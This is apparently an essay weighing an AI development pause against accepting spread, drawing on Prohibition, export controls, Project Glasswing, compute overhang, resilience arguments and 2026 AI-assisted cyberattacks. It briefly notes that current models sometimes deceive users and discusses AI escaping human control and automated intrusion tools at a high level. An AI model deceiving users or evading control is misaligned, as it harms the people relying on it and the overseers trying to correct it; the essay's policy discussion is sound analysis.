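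Some of the harm came from the ban itself. Officials required manufacturers to add poison to industrial alcohol so that nobody would drink it. Bootleggers stole it anyway and did not always remove the poison, and many of their customers died.

### Where control held, and where companies undid it

Controls tended to work best where people needed something bulky or had to buy from a few companies. Prohibition is the clearest example because it covered every kind of alcoholic drink at once. Warburton estimated that Americans drank about 70% less beer in the late 1920s than before the war, but about 10% more spirits and 65% more wine. Beer is bulky for its alcohol content, and most of it had come from large breweries that agents could easily find. Smugglers could hide spirits in a car, and families could make wine at home.

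By this analogy, training a frontier model is like industrial brewing, and running a downloaded model is more like making wine at home, though downloading a model takes even less effort.

The computer export limits fit the pattern less well. A few American and Japanese companies made nearly all the fast machines, so the controls should have been easy to maintain, yet the limit rose almost a thousandfold. Large companies are easy to regulate because governments know who they are, but they also lobby against the rules. The computer makers got higher limits for machines that most of them weren't yet making, and software companies that were losing foreign sales pressed for the looser encryption rules of 2000. The same could happen with AI chips. Nvidia, the most important company a pause would have to control, has already won permission to sell its H200 chips in China.

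The number of people who want what is banned also matters. Tens of millions of Americans already drank alcohol when Prohibition began, and juries and local police often sympathised with people who broke the law. Few people have wanted to train a frontier model, and even fewer could afford to. A ban on new training would therefore create far fewer offenders than a ban on models that people already use.

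Even the law that enforced Prohibition let Americans keep liquor they had bought before it took effect and drink it at home with their guests. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, as Reason reports its wording, makes no such allowance for a model that someone has already downloaded.

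## Is a pause worth having if it only delays the spread?

A pause would do little to keep the abilities of today's best models off home computers, but it could delay abilities that don't exist yet by several years. The delay would help most against dangers people might not recover from, such as an engineered disease or a superintelligent system nobody can control, and less against ordinary hacking, which good security can mostly stop.

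### A moving frontier and a fixed frontier

Laboratories keep building better models, and models that fit on a gaming card match them a year or more later. A pause would stop the laboratories' best models from improving, so once home AI had caught up, it would improve only as fast as the remaining research and hardware progress allowed.

Suppose a worldwide pause starts on 1 January 2027, when home AI is one year behind the frontier. After catching up, home AI progresses at a quarter of the old speed. The table shows which date's frontier it would match. Dates after January 2027 stand for the level laboratories would have reached without the pause.

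| January of | Home AI without a pause | Home AI with a pause |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | January 2026 | January 2026 |
| 2028 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| 2030 | January 2029 | July 2027 |
| 2032 | January 2031 | January 2028 |
| 2036 | January 2035 | January 2029 |

Home users would notice no difference in the first year. But the level of January 2029 would reach them in 2036 instead of 2030, six years late. In general, if an ability is L years beyond the frontier when the pause begins, and progress during the pause runs at a fraction r of its old speed, then

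delay = L × (1/r − 1)

With L = 2, the delay is six years if research continues at a quarter of its old speed (r = 1/4), and two years if it continues at half.

These figures are illustrative. Catching up could take much longer than a year if companies kept their last models on their own servers and nobody managed to distil them. But if companies go on publishing as they do now, an ability that frontier models already have on the first day of the pause (L = 0) reaches homes as soon as it would have without one.

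That is a problem for a popular plan, the "surgical" pause. Some participants in the debate that *Pause For Thought* reviewed wanted to wait until just before AI became dangerous to pause, because safety researchers learn more from advanced models. The pause would last slightly less than the careful developers' lead over their rivals, so a two-year lead would allow a pause of almost two years. But nobody knows how to recognise the right moment, and by then every ability just short of dangerous would already be on its way to home computers.

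### The adaptation buffer

Supporters of a pause want time for researchers to learn how to control advanced AI, for governments to set up institutions, and for everyone else to prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between an ability appearing at the frontier and becoming widely available. Defenders can use this time to prepare because they know what criminals will soon be able to do.

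A delay could give time to help power companies rework their security, or to build the newest AI abilities into defensive software before attackers get them. It could also give time to stockpile protective equipment against disease and develop vaccines that work on many viruses at once. Toner thinks this buffer can be lengthened if developers hold back open releases for a while, or if researchers forecast a danger sooner, for example by testing how much a model helps novices make a biological weapon. In 2025, she thought the buffer for known pathogens had already begun.

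Toner supports short delays but opposes trying to deny people an AI ability permanently. She asks readers to imagine that a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Governments could guard the big enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on a fixed level of AI ability would likewise become more intrusive and less effective each year.

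Her argument is about misuse, and she says it doesn't cover AI systems that escape human control. She doesn't call for a halt to training either, but a halt would make adaptation easier, because defenders could work through one list of threats without new ones arriving every few months.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave defenders a head start. *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Claude Mythos Preview would go to a group of large companies and institutions, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use.

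The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system famous for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

By June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then invited about 150 more organisations to join, many of them in power, water and healthcare. People still had to confirm each flaw, tell whoever maintained the program, write a fix and get users to install it, and this work, rather than finding flaws, had become the bottleneck.

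Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months of June. An early sign of competition came from AISI's test of a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, which a later version of Mythos Preview completed in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, followed about five months after Glasswing began. The buffer therefore lasted roughly half a year from April, and more time would clearly have helped because the backlog of repairs was still growing.

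Glasswing required only a company willing to restrict its own product, not a pause. A competitor could have ended the head start within weeks by publishing a comparable model in May.

### Would a pause end in a jump?

The usual objection to a temporary pause is the compute overhang. Chips and methods keep improving while large training runs are illegal, so when the ban ends, companies can use several years of improvements at once. Gradual progress lets researchers find faults in moderately capable models before stronger ones are built, and a sudden jump in capability would take that chance away.

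At the rates used earlier, the leading companies' effective computing power normally grows about 15-fold a year, partly because their budgets rise. The table shows how much it would jump after a five-year pause if their budgets stayed the same.

| Yearly improvement during the pause | Gain after five years | Equivalent in normal progress |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms 3×, chips 1.35× | 1,090-fold | 2.6 years |
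| Algorithms 1.7×, chips 1.35× | 64-fold | 1.5 years |
| Algorithms 1.7×, chips frozen | 14-fold | 1 year |

In the first case, the frontier would jump forward by 2.6 years' worth of progress, so about half of the five-year delay would remain. The jump could be larger if companies had spent the pause building data centres to serve customers, since they could switch these to training as soon as the law allowed.

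A pause can reduce the overhang if it also restricts chips and research, as MIRI's draft does, or if it raises the training limit in small steps. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who took part in the 2023 debate, doubted that governments would manage a gradual exit. She expected a culture war over when to end the pause, and pressure to end it quickly as countries outside it made progress.

The objection that a pause only delays the spread is strongest against a short pause with a fixed end, like the six months requested in the 2023 open letter. *Pause For Thought* noted that the debate's organisers could not find anyone to defend that version. The objection is weaker against a pause that lasts until developers can show their systems are safe, because researchers should by then know how to handle what comes next.

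### Would only the careful developers stop?

Belrose also feared that a pause would mainly constrain the companies most worried about safety, because they are the most likely to obey. The researchers least worried about safety could move to laboratories in countries that hadn't joined, or work for them remotely. Others could run illegal projects on rented foreign hardware. Governments outside the pause would invest more, seeing a chance to overtake the countries in it.

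David Manheim, who argued for international regulation in the same debate, replied that most treaties do some good even when they fall short of their aims. He pointed to arms limitation agreements and to the ban on CFCs, chemicals that damaged the ozone layer and had many profitable uses. He also thought critics were often attacking proposals nobody had made. He wanted a regulator that monitored frontier models, and pressure on countries that refused to set up anything similar.

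Belrose's objection is serious against the bills now before Congress, because a Chinese company could catch up within about six months if the United States paused alone. It is much weaker against a joint pause that controls large data centres, because careless developers need them as much as careful ones do.

She also worried that safety research would stagnate during a pause. She argued that before researchers had capable models to study, they relied on theory, much of which misled them. Daniel Filan, another participant, answered that some of the early theory had proved useful. Her point is weaker now, because a pause in 2023 would have left researchers studying GPT-4, while a pause today would leave them with models that carry out long tasks and sometimes deceive their users. Researchers could study these models for years, though they might learn little about how a much more intelligent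 system would behave.

### Does a long ban lead to repression?

Matthew Barnett argued in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) that a temporary halt could easily become permanent. In 2011, Germany suspended some of its nuclear power plants for three months, and the suspension became part of a complete phase-out. A law might require proof that an AI system is safe, which Barnett doubted anyone could supply within decades. Governments would also become more afraid to lift the ban as they saw the overhang grow. He put the chance of open-ended restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years at 10% to 50%.

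Such a ban would last only if it kept working as computing got cheaper. Barnett supposed that an international ban made computing hardware eleven times as expensive. The price of computing has historically halved every two to three years, so about 3.5 halvings, or seven to ten years, would cancel the increase. Better algorithms would shorten that time, and they come mostly from small experiments and shared ideas. To stop those, governments would have to monitor research and suppress ordinary speech worldwide. Barnett concluded, with some uncertainty, that a ban lasting more than a few decades would plausibly need a global police state.

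He did not accuse pause supporters of wanting one, and he agreed that if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, it would be worse. But he thought the evidence for catastrophe was too weak to justify the risk, and that habits formed under repression could outlast it. He noted that East Germans still vote differently from West Germans decades after reunification.

Supporters reply that a treaty is unlikely to lead to tyranny. Manheim observed that no arms treaty has done so yet. In *Pause For Thought*, Alexander argued that countries usually don't sign a treaty or it doesn't work, and that voters who dislike AI would turn against a ban once it interfered with their laptops and gaming PCs.

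Alexander is probably right about democracies, but he concedes that a pause would lapse before it became oppressive. His reply therefore supports a pause as a way to delay superintelligence on home computers, but not as a way to prevent it permanently. Barnett's objection hardly applies to a ten-year pause that leaves households alone. He said he was unsure whether a brief pause would do more good than harm.

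### What waiting costs

Barnett also counted the benefits people would miss during a pause, including greater wealth and cures for diseases. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would have saved a tenth of them, each year of waiting would mean six million more deaths. Some of the research into cures could continue with existing models, so the loss would be smaller than that, but it could still be very large.

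Alexander worried about other dangers that AI might help prevent. He put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%. Without AI, he thought humanity had a better than even chance of being dead or in steep decline within a century, most likely because of engineered diseases. At a constant rate, a 50% risk over a century is about 6.7% per decade. If the two outcomes were equally bad, a ten-year pause would have to cut the risk from AI from 20% to about 14% to break even.

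That calculation overstates the harm of waiting, because Alexander expected the other dangers to take generations to become acute, and decline is not as bad as extinction. He thought that short, carefully designed pauses could help a great deal. But if the risk from AI is only 1%, by the same calculation even eliminating it would not make up for the harm of a decade's delay.

### Accepting the spread

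Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, think governments should mostly accept the spread of capable AI and work to make society better able to withstand it. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* treats AI as a tool people can keep under control without drastic measures. They develop their argument about misuse in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute.

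One proposed alternative is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. When worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, began to cause billions of dollars of damage, companies improved their software, issued repairs faster and paid people who reported flaws. Governments didn't restrict access to computers. Later, automated tools became far better than any human at finding certain kinds of flaw. Although anyone could download them, they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.

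Kapoor and Narayanan argue that controls on access depend on a single chokepoint. If a breakthrough made training much cheaper, a society that had relied on those controls would have no other protection against the new abilities. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues similarly warn in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling how AI spreads becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks beneficial uses along with harmful ones.

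Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience has political disadvantages. Somebody has to pay for better security at schools, hospitals and small government offices, and many agencies have to cooperate, which the US government is bad at. It is much easier for a president to order a company to withhold a model. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that restricting access may help in the short run, so their view is compatible with Glasswing, but not with a pause lasting decades.

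### The attacks of autumn 2026

The cyberattacks of autumn 2026 are the first large test of this position. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers use programs that let an AI model carry out an intrusion step by step. The models are either cheap open ones or hosted ones that the attackers access through illegal resellers. These programs search exhaustively, adjust immediately after a failure and cost little.

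The most prominent one is ARTEX, free software that its makers presented as a tool for testing security. In an alert reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), the FBI said that some intruders using ARTEX gained high-level access in under three hours, and that the software lets people with minimal technical skill attack many targets at once. Its developer took it offline in October, but copies and modified versions kept circulating. In early November, researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet.

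Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission, in *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), counted 166 reports of data breaches from unauthorised access in April, 303 in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October. The daily rate in October was five times September's. The count exaggerates the number of separate attacks, because a company and its contractor may both report the same one. The figures don't record whether AI was used, although Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that it probably played a part in many of the breaches.

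On 5 December the FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) of campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement. The title is misleading because a presidential order makes the agency write "super intelligence" where others write "artificial intelligence" (Skinner, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, 2026).

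None of the weaknesses the NCSC had seen attackers exploit was new, and the agency judged that good security practice could prevent nearly all of the attacks. The FBI recommends putting fewer systems on the open internet, giving programs credentials that expire quickly, and cutting off compromised accounts automatically. These defences already exist and nobody has to confiscate a model to use them, which supports Kapoor and Narayanan's argument.

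However, organisations had known about such weaknesses for years without fixing them, so even effective resilience measures can come too late. David Chismon of the NCSC expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defence is not yet reliable. An attacker loses little when an AI agent makes a mistake, but a mistake by a defender's agent could shut down a hospital's computers.

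The NCSC's reassurance may not last either. On 1 December it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two models had already solved AISI's hardest hacking test, in which the testers had planted no flaw to find. Basic precautions protect less well against a flaw nobody knew about. If downloadable models stay six to seven months behind the leading models in cybersecurity, as they have recently, they could have this ability by the middle of 2027.

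A pause that started in September would not have prevented the autumn attacks, because the models already existed. An earlier pause might have weakened the attacks, depending on which models the attackers used. A pause today could stop further advances, but what companies publish would still determine whether the ability AISI has just measured reaches home users.

### Why software is the easy case

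Software makers can repair flaws quickly, and AI speeds this up. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most servers, received more than a thousand security repairs in October. The extra time from a pause is useful for repairing software, but people can survive without it.

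Protecting people from a new disease takes longer than sending out a software patch. Suppose the number of people with an engineered disease doubles every week and the first vaccine doses arrive after 100 days. Cases would double about 14 times before then, growing from 100 to about 1.6 million. Even if an AI model designed the vaccine in an afternoon, testing, manufacturing and delivering it would still take time. Resilience therefore has to work before the outbreak or in its first days, through stockpiled masks, early detection and checks on people who order DNA.

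Kapoor and Narayanan are more optimistic about biology because governments can tighten control of the materials and equipment an attacker needs. Such controls would not stop AI from supplying practical skill, however. Delay is worth more in biology than in cybersecurity because vaccine factories and disease monitoring take years to build, but it is worth nothing if governments don't build them.

Resilience may not help against a superintelligent system, because it depends on people surviving the early failures, and Yudkowsky thinks they would not. Toner is much less hopeful about adapting to such a system than about adapting to misuse, because humanity has no experience with machines more capable than itself. For people who expect such a system soon, even a few years' delay could justify enormous sacrifices, provided researchers use the time to make progress on control. People who think AI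 will remain a controllable tool see those as large sacrifices for slightly better cybersecurity.

In the 2023 debate, Belrose persuaded Manheim that the two sides differ mostly in their predictions and much less in their values. Those who expected AI to be controllable opposed a pause. Manheim thought most of those who didn't expect this would change their minds about a particular system if they saw good evidence that it was safe.
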